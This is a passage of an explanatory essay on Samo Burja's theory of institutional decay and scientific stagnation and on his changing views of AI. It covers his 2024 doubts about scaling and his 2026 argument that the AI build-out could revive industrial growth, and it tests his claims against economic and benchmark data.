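# Samo Burja on whether AI can reverse scientific and technological stagnation

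## Burja's explanation of stagnation, 2020 to 2022

Samo Burja is a Slovenian writer and consultant who studies how institutions arise, work and decay. In 2017 he founded Bismarck Analysis, a consulting firm that investigates political and institutional questions. He has also been a research fellow at the Long Now Foundation, where he studied how institutions endure, and at the Foresight Institute, where he studied how they shape technology. *Great Founder Theory*, a book-length draft, sets out the idea behind most of his work, that a few people shape history through the institutions they create and that a society declines when nobody can maintain or replace those institutions. In essays for the magazine Palladium between 2020 and 2022, Burja applied this idea to stagnation, a long slowdown in scientific discovery or new physical technology even as spending and the number of researchers grow.

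Burja writes little about artificial intelligence in those essays, but his explanation of stagnation is relevant to it. He attributes stagnation to a shortage of organisations that work and of people who understand why they work. This is a different shortage from the one addressed by a common hope for AI, that cheap and abundant intelligence will revive science and industry.

### Institutions and the knowledge inside them

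Burja uses the term social technology for an intentionally designed way for people to work together, such as the factory, the research university or the joint-stock company. In Palladium's *Digital Salon with Samo Burja* (2020), a conversation with the magazine's editors, he argued that individuals and small groups invent social technologies, but only rarely, and that this scarcity limits large historical change. He considers Napoleon's conscription system, methods of command and legal code more important than his battles.

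A functional institution is an organisation that achieves its purpose. Burja thinks these are rare, and that most other organisations are poor copies of them. In From the New World's *Samo Burja Transcript*, a podcast interview from 2022 (dated by its references to the war in Ukraine), he described how functional institutions stop working. Circumstances change after the founders have gone, and nobody left knows what to turn the organisation into. Every procedure acquires staff whose jobs depend on keeping it. Employees learn to withhold information from their managers, because it is hard to dismiss someone whose work no manager understands.

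Repair requires a live player, Burja's term for a person or small group that can act successfully in unfamiliar circumstances without a script. A dead player follows a script, and may do so competently until circumstances change. In the 2020 conversation, Burja treated the coronavirus as a rough test of which institutions still had live players in charge, and judged that very few had adapted.

Much of what keeps an institution going is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pass on by working together and that documents do not fully capture. Burja's examples include a surgeon's manual skill and the way senior engineers teach junior ones how a codebase really works. In *Intellectual Dark Matter*, he groups tacit knowledge with lost and proprietary knowledge, which observers have to infer because institutions could not run on visible knowledge alone.

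Knowledge succession means passing on the understanding that created a practice, as well as the routine of carrying it out. In an excerpt from his book draft, Burja calls a tradition dead when its texts and outward forms survive but the full understanding does not, as with scholars who can recite Aristotle but cannot argue as he did. Students of a dead tradition may pass every test without this understanding, which Burja calls counterfeit understanding. The harm appears later, because people who never learned the principles that generated a body of knowledge cannot rebuild lost parts or add new ones. On this account, a research field can keep its staff, budget and textbooks while losing the ability to discover anything.

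### How industrial society wears out

Burja's fullest account of decline from these years is *The End of Industrial Society*, published in Palladium in 2021. He proposes the Industrial Revolution as the leading candidate for the core of modern civilisation, acknowledges that this is disputable, and traces how the revolution used up what it depended on.

Burja's explanation begins in early modern Britain, before the factories. Britain had an aristocratic code of truthful speech, best exemplified by the Royal Society, and a Protestant idea of friendship that let strangers trust one another by default. A merchant could spend years out of contact on the other side of the world while his partners relied on his word. Long-distance trade based on this trust gave cities a market in materials that could keep pace with their market in labour. Factory discipline then turned the urban workforce into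 what Burja calls "an army of production".

Industry then broke up the society it had grown from. Between 1604 and 1914 Parliament passed more than 5,200 enclosure acts, which turned common land into private estates, and the people who had worked that land moved to the cities. Hands-on owners such as Matthew Boulton, who armed his workers in 1791 to defend his factory against rioters, gave way to absentee magnates. Professional standards replaced friendship between believers, and committees replaced gentlemen who told each other the truth. These substitutes worked for a time, and Burja gives much of the credit to American marketing, which taught factory workers and their families how to live with a stream of new products.

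Burja attributes stagnation to failed succession. The founders of marketing, and their counterparts in science, politics and industry, worked from first principles, sometimes through strange spiritual practices and ideological cults. Their successors grew up with what the founders had built and learned how to operate it, but not why it had been designed that way.

When industrial growth slowed, workers could not return to the countryside, which had itself become a resource base for industry, so Western societies created white-collar jobs for them. Burja considers much of this work dysfunctional and observes that decay is far less visible in bureaucracies than in factories. A society in this position first loses production, then the workers' practical knowledge, and finally the advanced technology that depended on both. It cannot simply industrialise again, because it no longer has the trust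 and habits that made industrialisation possible the first time.

Official statistics might not reveal a decline in wealth. In Burja's example, wealth shrinks by 1% a year for a century while reported gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output, grows by 2% a year. If both start at 100, after one year wealth is 99 and GDP is 102, a gap few people would notice. After ten years the figures are about 90 and 122. After a hundred, wealth has fallen to 37 and GDP has risen to 724, nearly twenty times as much.

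The calculation shows how a small yearly discrepancy could hide a large decline, but it is not evidence of one. It also compares a stock (assets) with a flow (output), and a country can truthfully report rising output for some years while it runs down its assets. Burja gives the Soviet Union as a real example. Its own measure of output showed thirty years of solid growth during its era of stagnation, and he writes that American economists noticed the error only after the collapse.

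Two of the essay's conclusions matter for AI. Burja concludes that neither "mere technical innovation" nor small changes in economic policy can cure these symptoms. He thinks an escape would require new social technologies of production and knowledge, and suggests beginning with a new basis for friendship and a kind of truthfulness that is compatible with political loyalty.

Burja's other conclusion concerns the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a phrase he attributes to an unnamed economist. AI appears only once in the essay, in that economist's list of the technologies that define the new revolution. Burja replies that a true fourth revolution would mean a whole new stack of social technologies, and asks whether the "internet of things" (everyday devices connected to a network) qualifies. He thinks the answer is too obvious to state. He does not assess AI separately. His argument implies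 that AI also fell short in 2021, but he does not say so, and by 2026 he was arguing that building data centres could restart industrial growth.

His direct statement on AI from this period, in From the New World, has little to do with institutions. Most of AI's successes, he said, "rely on vast databases of human behavior". GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could write a good high-school essay because people had put so many essays of that standard online. Burja thought developers were nowhere near exhausting this material. Still, he would not have been surprised to see AI run into unexpected barriers in the coming years and decades, since it had done better at symbolic work than at installing plumbing. One could connect this to tacit knowledge, which by its nature is scarce in written records, though Burja did not do so there. He also cautioned that automatic systems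 need maintenance, so a society with a shrinking population cannot escape its dependence on human attention.

### Adoption and patronage

In *How Social Engineering Drives Technology*, Burja (2020) argued that a society must reorganise itself before an invention comes into mass use. Mass use of the car required highways, suburbs to commute from and places worth driving to. People also had to learn to drive, and somebody had to design and teach the new habits. Without such changes, an invention remains a curiosity, like the eighteenth-century automaton with beautiful handwriting. Burja suggested that the self-driving cars of the 2010s might prove to be similar curiosities. That now looks wrong, since Waymo carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. His broader argument is more plausible, because Waymo needed permits and willing riders as well as software.

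Resistance also begins earlier, inside the organisations that are supposed to invent. A new idea is by definition a minority view, and Burja contends that minority views almost never survive a committee unless a powerful supporter leaves the committee little choice. The Manhattan Project and the NASA of the Moon landings had a clear goal and, for a while, enough political backing to overcome inertia. Burja thinks their present-day successors mostly defend their budgets.

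He contrasts them with SpaceX, which was about to fly two astronauts into orbit, almost nine years after the last Space Shuttle flight. He called this "not a success of privatization but circumvention", and credited it to a live player, Elon Musk, who had found a way around a decaying bureaucracy. This is probably his best example, because the country and the customer stayed the same while the organisation changed. But it also complicates his argument a little, because NASA commissioned the capsule and paid for much of its development, so the old institution could at least still hire a better one.

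*Science Needs Sovereigns* extends Burja's argument to basic research. Palladium's *Samo Burja* page dates the essay to October 2022, which fits its mention of King Charles III; a newsletter reprint gives May 2021, before his accession. Burja argues that a new field cannot begin with institutional approval, because if its researchers could justify their hypotheses to administrators, the field would already be mature. Professional procedures exclude the most original people along with the cranks, a complaint he later developed into a criticism of universities. Somebody therefore has to vouch for promising scientists before they have a record that a committee can assess, and Burja thinks only the very powerful can do so. A rich donor can fund a field without making it respectable, whereas Charles II could make experimental science respectable by granting the Royal Society its charter. A modern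 example is Klaus Schmidt, the archaeologist who promoted the 11,000-year-old site of Göbekli Tepe and who, in Burja's telling, succeeded by convincing the Turkish government more than Western academia.

Burja acknowledges that individual patrons sometimes back the wrong people. He cites Stalin, who promoted the biologist Trofim Lysenko, rejected Mendelian genetics and set Soviet genetics back by decades. Burja argues that individuals at least have a chance of backing the right people, whereas bureaucracies only pretend to bet. Whether the gains from good choices outweigh the damage from bad ones depends on how often each occurs, and a handful of famous patrons is too small a sample to show that.

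### The rival explanation: harder ideas

Economists have offered a different account of the slowdown, in which institutions play little part. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Their best-known case is the semiconductor. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law, but keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher therefore contributed about one eighteenth as much as before. Over four decades, that is a fall of nearly 7% a year, or a halving about every ten years. The four economists also found declining research productivity in crop yields and medicine.

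Benjamin Jones had already proposed a mechanism in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. People respond by studying longer or specialising more narrowly, and narrow specialists need teams. Jones found the expected pattern among inventors, who were older at their first patent, more specialised and more likely to work in teams.

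Which of the two accounts one accepts greatly affects what one expects of AI. In the economists' equation, a capable AI system counts as additional researchers, and one that can absorb a whole literature also eases the burden of knowledge. More intelligence then directly counters stagnation, but the amount has to keep growing. If research productivity fell at the rate seen in semiconductors, the combined human and AI research workforce would have to double every decade just to hold progress steady.

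If failing institutions cause stagnation, extra intelligence may only produce more good ideas that committees reject and factories cannot make. This is an implication of Burja's theory, which he did not apply to AI in this way between 2020 and 2022. The theory also allows a more hopeful implication, that AI could let a live player with a small staff do the work of a bureaucracy and so bypass it.

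Harder ideas explain the semiconductor figures better than Burja's account does. Chip makers are competitive firms that delivered what they promised for decades, yet they still needed ever more researchers. Bloom and his co-authors estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so their data can't distinguish an overstaffed laboratory from a difficult problem. The growth of teams that Jones found is similarly ambiguous. But competition should limit overstaffing, and it would take an enormous amount of overstaffing to produce an eighteenfold rise. Burja's account is stronger where an organisation loses something it could once do, as NASA lost the means to launch its own astronauts in 2011.

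### What the historical cases can bear

Some sympathetic readers have worried about Burja's evidence. One commenter on *Functional Institutions are the exception*, an essay from the book draft, liked it and agreed with many of its claims, but objected that it made them in rapid succession and supported them mostly with anecdotes or simple models. Burja replied that the supporting evidence was in the works the essay linked to. He also defended the style, arguing that the signs of academic diligence are easy to fake and that a plain argument is easier to judge.

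The main difficulty is selection, and longer references would not remove it. Napoleon, Charles II and Musk are in the essays because something they did succeeded. To show that live players and powerful patrons cause progress, Burja would also need to count the patrons who backed nothing of value and the committees that innovated without a founder in charge. The argument is also somewhat circular, since a live player is by definition someone who acts successfully. And the causation could run the other way. Teams may grow and reviewers may become more cautious because a field's easy discoveries are gone, and an observer who studies only the institution will mistake these changes for the cause of the slowdown.

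Comparisons over time are also hard to interpret, because the task can change along with the institution. In the 2022 interview, Burja compared the American reconstruction of Europe after 1945 with the collapse of the Afghan state in 2021, and concluded that the United States had lost a capability in between. He may be right, but Germany and France were industrial countries before the war and Afghanistan was not. Individual cases also need checking. The 2020 essay on technology claims that British intelligence probably killed Alan Turing, although the coroner's verdict was suicide.

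Older examples are even weaker, by Burja's own reasoning. In *Our Knowledge of History Decays Over Time*, Burja and Landau-Taylor (2023) argue that knowledge of the past can only shrink over time. Tacit knowledge leaves few documents, so it must be among the hardest things to trace in an ancient society.

Burja has at least proposed ways to check for decline that do not depend on a historian's judgement. When a listener to the Palladium conversation asked for objective measures, he was wary of financial ones such as savings rates and turned to physical traces. Greenland ice cores contain lead from Roman mining, and the amount falls as the mining declines. He would also watch for sudden drops in population and the disappearance of fragile, expensive technologies, such as today's large particle colliders. These measures can detect a decline but don't help much in identifying its cause, since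 lead in the ice would fall whether institutions had decayed or the best ore had run out. A better test of the two explanations would be to add much more intelligence to existing institutions and see whether discovery speeds up, which nobody could do in 2022.

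## AI progress as the work of a few scientists, 2024

Burja gave his fullest account of how AI itself advances in *AI Live Players*, an interview with Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The episode came out on 4 September 2024, eight days before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Burja was therefore judging AI after a period of slow progress, just before it sped up.

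In the interview, Burja treated AI as a science that could stagnate. If it kept working only as it did in 2024, he saw no chance that it would raise economic growth to 5 or 6% a year, or automate work fast enough to offset the labour shortage. He thought investors overvalued computing power and undervalued the science, which he believed depended on a few people and on institutions that would protect them.

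### Engineering ahead of theory

Burja estimated that the physics used to design supersonic aircraft is 80 to 90% settled. AI developers have no comparable theory. They train a larger model, or train one on different data, and then find out what it can do. Burja therefore called a large training run a scientific experiment, and compared the industry to a world that had built dozens of Large Hadron Colliders. He had interviewed the best AI scientists he could find, and they disagreed with one another.

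This made him doubt forecasts based on scaling. Moore's law could serve as Intel's business plan because physicists understood semiconductors. Nobody understood large models this way, so "we could encounter scientific barriers at any point". He also thought the evidence had already undermined the so-called scaling laws, because more computing power no longer brought huge improvements and developers kept finding ways to get the same results with less.

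That criticism partly misreads the laws. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, set them out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They measured a model's loss, roughly its average error in predicting the next piece of text, and found that it falls as a small power of the computing power used in training:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

With that exponent, ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times by about 21%. The hypothesis included diminishing returns from the start. Burja's argument about what the laws leave out is stronger, because they describe prediction error, and no theory predicts whether a given fall in error will enable a model to prove a theorem or run an errand.

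Burja told Labenz that he would keep a table of who owned how much computing power and update it every six months, but would bet on the company with the best AI scientists. By scientists he meant people with exceptional minds and a deep passion for the subject who are not easily confused by marketing or social pressure, not software engineers or data scientists. His examples were Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. He thought curiosity was the right motive. He also said, without giving evidence, that mathematicians whose fear of AI led them into the field would become good engineers but mediocre scientists.

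Burja still gave computing power some weight. He advised the next American president to prepare for a possible hardware race with industrial policies for chips and energy.

### Universities and the early OpenAI

Burja thinks scientists and businesspeople conflict inside any company that employs both, because scientists try to find out what is wrong with the current approach while businesspeople have to promote it. Universities should be where scientists can work free of this conflict, but he argued that they now train people to be agreeable.

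Burja explains this through the history of universities. The Prussian research university of the nineteenth century combined teaching with original research and sheltered obsessive scholars. The United States adopted the model and expanded it to serve much of the population, and a degree became a necessary step in a career. Universities then had to both distribute good jobs and produce science, which he considers a contradiction. Students who want those jobs have reason to please their examiners, which people who would overturn a field are often bad at. Burja admitted that "we do not know what to replace universities with".

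The scientists he admires don't fit this argument well. Hassabis earned his doctorate at University College London and Sutskever at Toronto, one of the largest universities in North America. Burja noticed that Canadian universities do unusually well in AI, and challenged Labenz to name a brilliant AI scientist from Harvard. Kaplan would have been a fair answer, although his Harvard doctorate was in physics. Mass universities evidently still train some original people, so Burja's argument is stronger as a claim about whom they keep and promote.

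Burja cites OpenAI as an institution that did better. He recalled that before ChatGPT, people made fun of the company for releasing white papers instead of products. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had recruited the best researchers they could find and given them something like tenure. Burja believed that nobody could recreate this arrangement in the market of 2024, and that it was decaying at OpenAI itself as people such as Sutskever and Dario Amodei left. He thought the less famous scientists who had worked beside them were underrated and worth poaching. In the terms of his earlier essays, these scientists had the tacit knowledge.

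Burja said that after ChatGPT, companies "strip mined" universities of their good AI scientists, and that none of Sutskever's type remained there. The second claim was an exaggeration, since Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural networks, was still a professor in Montreal.

In what he called his spiciest opinion, Burja also said that if ChatGPT had not gone viral, OpenAI's original team would still be together and theory would be advancing faster. The timing of the departures casts doubt on at least the first claim. Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Sutskever, however, left after its release, in May 2024.

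Burja proposed that governments create an AI counterpart to DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which people of any one ideology would hold at most half of the posts. He opposed making such work secret because he expected secrecy to produce only "waste shielded from oversight".

The history of AI could count as evidence for Burja's theory of institutions, though he did not draw that conclusion in the interview. On this reading, AI alone escaped stagnation because a few unusual organisations shielded its researchers from both committees and customers. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research is a better example than any he gave. From 2004 it funded a small programme on neural networks under Geoffrey Hinton, when most of the field had given up on them, and Sutskever was Hinton's student. Eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large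 language models, in 2017, so a very large company could also protect researchers in this way.

But protecting scientists does not guarantee results. Facebook opened a laboratory with academic freedom and open publication in 2013, yet the company, now called Meta, fell behind in language models. OpenAI's leading scientists were also free to choose their approach, and they soon decided to build larger models, which required enormous amounts of computing power. Amodei co-authored the paper on scaling laws, and in 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm to pay for the larger models.

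### Scaling after September 2024

The clearest record of what happened next is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Burja's impression of slow progress was fair when he spoke, because the best public model then scored 130, less than four points above GPT-4, which was almost eighteen months old.

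The pace then more than doubled. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A point on the index has no fixed meaning, but Epoch found the same acceleration in some other measures. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

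So AI did not hit the barrier that Burja thought possible, and by 2026 he expected further scaling himself. But the way AI avoided the barrier fits his argument fairly well, because it took a new method that size alone did not match. Developers make reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, rewarding a model when its long chain of reasoning leads to a correct answer. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 and OpenAI's largest model at the time, was not trained this way. It scored 137.6, five points below the reasoning model o1, which was released ten weeks earlier.

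However, reasoning is also a new way to use computing power, both in training and each time a model answers. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Because new ideas and new machines arrived at the same time, the index cannot separate their effects.

### People or computing power

A critic can agree that new methods matter and still deny that they depend on a few exceptional people. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten ingenious designs. If he is right, any team with enough chips will eventually find the next method, and the teams are more or less interchangeable.

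The spread of reasoning models fits this view. Within six months of OpenAI's first release, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic all had their own. Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026, rated Google's best model level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, close behind two other models from Anthropic and OpenAI that tied for first. OpenAI's results are even harder for Burja to explain. After losing the team whose departure he had taken as a sign of decay, the company set ten of the thirteen records that Epoch AI lists for reasoning models between September 2024 and June 2026.

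Computing power does not predict the ranking very well either. Epoch's scores show how far several challengers were behind the best public model when they released their own:

| Model | Company | Release | Score | Best score then | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 133.0 | 144.6 | 11.6 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 146.9 | 147.5 | 0.6 |
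| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | 152.6 | 158.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 157.3 | 162.5 | 5.2 |

Epoch's scores are estimates, with 90% intervals that extend up to 4.5 points from them. Grok 4's interval runs from 145.3 to 148.5, which includes the leader's score, so the two were effectively level. That supports the view that computing power drives progress, since xAI was only two years old and had built one of the world's largest AI data centres. The two Chinese companies' results support Burja's view, because they came close to the leader even though American export controls restricted their access to the best chips. Meta had more chips than almost anyone in April 2025, but its model scored far below the leader. That summer it hired researchers from its rivals on extraordinary pay, and its next major model halved the gap. Meta was also spending more on data centres, so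 this at most suggests that the new researchers made the difference.

Burja would probably reply that the teams look interchangeable because they come from the same source. This is an inference from his theory, but his advice to poach the colleagues of great scientists is consistent with it. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and researchers move constantly between the leading companies, taking their practical knowledge with them. He could add that copying a method is easier than discovering it, so how quickly rivals catch up is little evidence of who will make the next discovery. DeepSeek is a problem for the first argument, since it recruited mainly from Chinese universities and did not grow out of those companies. The second argument is stronger, but it makes his bet less useful, because the company with the best scientists may not stay ahead for long if rivals can copy a breakthrough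 within months.

### Architectures, agents and the companies that survived

Burja expected "architectural revolutions" that would improve on the transformer. He pointed out that a different technique, diffusion, was already generating most images, and he imagined an eventual periodic table of different kinds of intelligence. By late 2026 developers had modified the transformer without replacing it. Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI used looped transformers, which pass data through some of the same layers several times, for part of its Astra model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a small model that runs its middle layers three times for every token, or fragment of text. The newsletter Latent Space called Astra OpenAI's first "Stargate and lightly looped" model. Stargate is the company's data-centre programme, so here too a change in design came with more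 computing power.

His scepticism about agents has held up less well. In 2024 he asked why transformers "melt down into incoherence" when a program runs them in a loop to pursue a goal, and wondered whether agency might require a very different process. The question was reasonable for the systems he had seen, but transformers with further training now work on their own for long periods. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so that a computer can check every step.

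Burja also expected most AI companies to fold within a few years, leaving the giants and the laboratories they finance. He was right about the very top, where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set all thirteen of those records, and Microsoft and Amazon had put billions into OpenAI and Anthropic. But many other companies are still competing. Mistral, Moonshot and MiniMax all released models in 2026, as did Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that did not exist when Burja spoke. Some early companies, such as Stability AI, have no model in Epoch's table after 2023, but a company can stop competing to build the best language model without closing. Sutskever's own start-up, Safe Superintelligence, would test a bet on scientists most directly. It had no model in the table by August 2026, though it had planned not to release products along the way.

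One of Burja's forecasts remains open until September 2029. He offered to bet anyone that superintelligence, in the sense of artificial general intelligence (AGI), would not arrive within five years. According to Latent Space, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that AGI had arrived. Two months later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Burja and anyone who takes the bet would first need to agree on a definition of AGI.

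## The AI build-out as a new industrial revolution, 2026

By mid-2026 Burja had become much more hopeful about what AI could do for the economy. In 2024 he had doubted that AI as it then worked would raise growth, and had warned that scaling might hit a barrier. Now he argued that the AI build-out might be "big enough to restart the engine of industrial society". He made this argument in The Singularity's *The AI Boom Is Actually an Industrial Revolution*, a podcast interview from the day before SpaceX's initial public offering. *Samo Burja on Growth, Energy, and AI* (Jaffee and Burja, 2026), a conversation published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, covered similar ground. In both, Burja described AI as a demand shock that would spread through energy, manufacturing and construction.

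The argument treats AI as a source of demand, so it can hold even if the models discover nothing, as long as companies keep paying for the machines that run them. Burja also has some money at stake, since he said that his own investments largely follow his firm's published conclusions. The podcast was the first episode of a series about investing in AI, and its host was planning a fund on the same theme.

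### From chips to cement

Burja's argument depends on AI progress continuing to come from scaling. If it does, he thinks it will need at least a hundred times as much computing power. He sees companies making different bets on this. Anthropic, as he describes it, hopes that automated researchers will find better methods, so that today's data centres might almost be enough. SpaceX, Google and Nvidia have all shown interest in putting data centres in orbit, which makes sense only if AI needs far more hardware. Burja accepts that a new architecture could bring gains of ten to fifty times without special chips. Most of the industrial demand might then never arrive, though he did not say so.

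Burja expects the money to go mainly to companies that make physical things. AI developers compete fiercely because customers can get a slightly worse model for almost nothing. He said South Korea has no AI companies that matter, yet its stock market soared because the country makes electronics.

Nvidia has its processors made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC buys the machines that print circuits onto silicon from ASML, a Dutch company, and ASML buys extremely smooth mirrors from Carl Zeiss in Germany. Data centres also need more electricity than the grid can provide, so their owners buy gas turbines, whose metal parts have to survive repeated heating and cooling. The supply chain also includes steel, cement and the workers who install the equipment.

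Larger production runs should then make each of these products cheaper. Burja compares them to sports cars, which are expensive partly because a few buyers must cover the entire development cost. If a company made five million of one model, the price would approach that of an ordinary SUV.

How much cheaper depends on the product. Suppose that the unit cost falls by 20% each time manufacturers double the total number they have made. (This is an illustration, not Burja's figure, though solar panels have done about as well.) A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so the new cost, as a share of the old one, is:

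0.8^3.3 ≈ 0.48

The product would cost a little under half as much as before. But the total in this calculation includes everything the industry has ever made. If turbine makers had already built forty years' worth of turbines at the current rate, they would need twenty years to double the total even if they doubled their annual output tomorrow. New products such as AI servers can become cheaper much sooner.

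Cheaper mirrors and stronger alloys would then find uses outside AI, though Burja did not say which. He also expects clean energy to become affordable because people use more power, not less. He conceded that data centres will probably increase carbon emissions at first.

Burja thinks present-day industry could deliver one more tenfold increase in computing power. A second would require something new, such as fusion power, data centres in orbit, or robots that pour the cement and place the steel for new factories. Such robots need chips and could also help build chip factories, so the process would reinforce itself.

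Burja also likes the politics of this future. He called the scaling hypothesis the most "pro-human" one, because it implies that nobody can build a superintelligence without the cooperation of a whole industrial society. TSMC has power over Nvidia, Nvidia has power over Anthropic, and the American government has power over ASML.

### Growth in the supplier countries

Burja's main evidence was Taiwan, whose economy he thought had just grown by 10%. He expected similar growth in South Korea and suggested that the Netherlands might "suddenly and seemingly randomly" reach 10% if the boom continued.

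A single industry can produce growth like this if it is large enough. Its contribution is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its own growth rate. Burja supposed that TSMC and the companies around it might grow by 50 or 60% in a year. In another illustration that is not his, if an industry makes up 18% of the economy and grows by 55%, it adds:

0.18 × 55% ≈ 10 percentage points

Haver Analytics' *From Foundries to Fortunes* puts Taiwan's chip industry at $166 billion in 2024, equal to about a fifth of the country's GDP. If that figure counts sales, the comparison exaggerates the industry's share of GDP, because sales include the cost of imported materials.

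Taiwan has done even better than Burja thought. Its economy was 14.55% larger in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (*Taiwan Raises 2026 GDP Growth Outlook to 16-Year High*, 2026), and growth was 14.36% in the third quarter (EconoTimes, *Taiwan GDP Grows 14.36% as AI Demand Lifts Third-Quarter Output*, 2026). In late November the government forecast growth of 13.28% for the whole year, the fastest since 1978 (EconoTimes, *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand*, 2026).

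South Korea's results are more mixed. Xinhua's *S. Korea's central bank raises 2027 growth forecast to 4.1 pct* (2026) gives the central bank's forecast for 2026 as 3.9%, the best since 2021 but far below 10%. Yet exports in October were worth 93.7% more than a year earlier. Xinhua's *S. Korea's real GDP grows 1.0 pct on quarter in Q3* (2026) helps to explain the gap between growth and exports. The quarterly growth rates it lists imply that real GDP rose by about 3.3% over the year to the third quarter, while real gross domestic income, which measures what the country's output can buy, rose by 18.8%. Most of the gain in income came from a steep rise in the price of Korean chips rather than from higher output.

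The Dutch forecast looks unlikely. ASML's sales in 2024 were about €28 billion, or 2.5% of Dutch GDP. Burja thinks the companies around ASML are together at least as large as ASML, and probably two or three times its size, which would put the whole group at 5 to 10% of GDP. That estimate is generous because many of these companies sell to ASML, so it counts some work twice. If the group grew by 55%, it would add 3 to 5.5 percentage points to Dutch GDP growth. To add 10 points, the group would have to double within a year, even if it made up 10% of GDP. The Dutch economy grew by only about 2% in 2025.

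These are also small economies. Burja said that China is too large to benefit in the same way, although he guessed that the Pearl River Delta, its electronics centre, would show 10% growth if it were a separate country. By the same reasoning, Taiwan's growth is weak evidence of how much the build-out can add to the world economy.

The boom has been uneven even within the supplier countries. Lee (2026), in *Chip exports drive Korea's Q3 growth to 1%, triple BOK forecast*, reports that Korean manufacturing grew 2% in the third quarter and services only 0.2%, while household consumption fell slightly. In Taiwan, a research institute cited in EconoTimes' *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand* (2026) found the gains concentrated among AI suppliers. But there are some signs of a wider effect. An analyst in TaiwanPlus' *Academia Sinica Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Growth Forecast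 to 10.16%* said people with AI jobs or shares were spending more and exports from traditional industries had begun to grow again.

Demand also has to keep rising to keep producing growth. In *Gas turbines the unsung kingmakers*, the newsletter writer abhayterminal estimates the largest cloud companies' capital spending at about $400 billion a year and expects it to approach $750 billion by 2028. If spending then leveled off, their suppliers would stay busy but have no reason to expand. Taiwan's government already expects growth to slow to 6.51% next year, which would still be very fast for a rich country.

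### Higher prices before lower ones

A sudden increase in demand usually raises prices first, and unit costs fall only later, if at all. New factories take years to build, and until they open, data centres compete with other buyers for the same equipment.

abhayterminal estimates that data centres' share of gas turbine orders rose from zero in early 2024 to 21% by the third quarter of 2025. Utilities and factories then rushed to order turbines too, for fear of missing out. *The equipment wall*, by aroko, reports that by early 2026 GE Vernova, one of the few large manufacturers, had a backlog of $163 billion, and its biggest turbines were sold out through 2028 and mostly through 2030. The technology news site The Information reported that the company had raised its prices and profit margins and was buying back shares.

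Those buybacks are awkward for Burja's argument, because the company could have spent the money on new factories. But its caution is understandable, since turbine makers expanded for an American boom around 2000 and were left with too much capacity when it ended. If they believe the AI boom will end the same way, they may prefer to keep prices high rather than make more turbines.

Burja partly accepts this objection in his investment advice. He recommended companies that supply liquefied natural gas because he expects American data centres to burn so much gas that prices rise in Europe and China. Some existing industries would then pay more for energy so that a new one can grow. Similarly, anyone else who needs Korea's chips has to pay the same prices as the AI industry.

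High prices could still lead to Burja's outcome, because they give manufacturers a reason to expand. The Information reported, in an article on utilities' new spending, that American electricity demand had barely grown for twenty years before the build-out. An industry with so little growth in demand has little reason to build plants or train engineers.

Equipment is only one of the shortages. The Wealth Advisor's *AI power and infrastructure needs boomed in 2025* says that connecting new generating equipment to the American grid can take more than a decade. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* estimates that the United States will have to produce 10 to 20% more natural gas to power the new data centres. According to the report, this is technically possible, and the main obstacles are "institutional and regulatory".

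The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to double their electricity use by 2030, according to the Bundesbank's *Already here, not yet everywhere*. They used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and that share would rise to just under 3%.

That forecast suggests a limit to Burja's mechanism. Twice the electricity can run a hundred times the computing power only if each unit of energy does fifty times as much computing. The required efficiency gain is actually smaller, because AI's share of data-centre electricity is growing and the hundredfold increase may take until well after 2030. Even so, much of that increase would have to come from more efficient chips. That would benefit TSMC and ASML, but it would create much less demand for turbines, steel and cement than "two orders of magnitude" suggests.

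### Why Burja still expects failure

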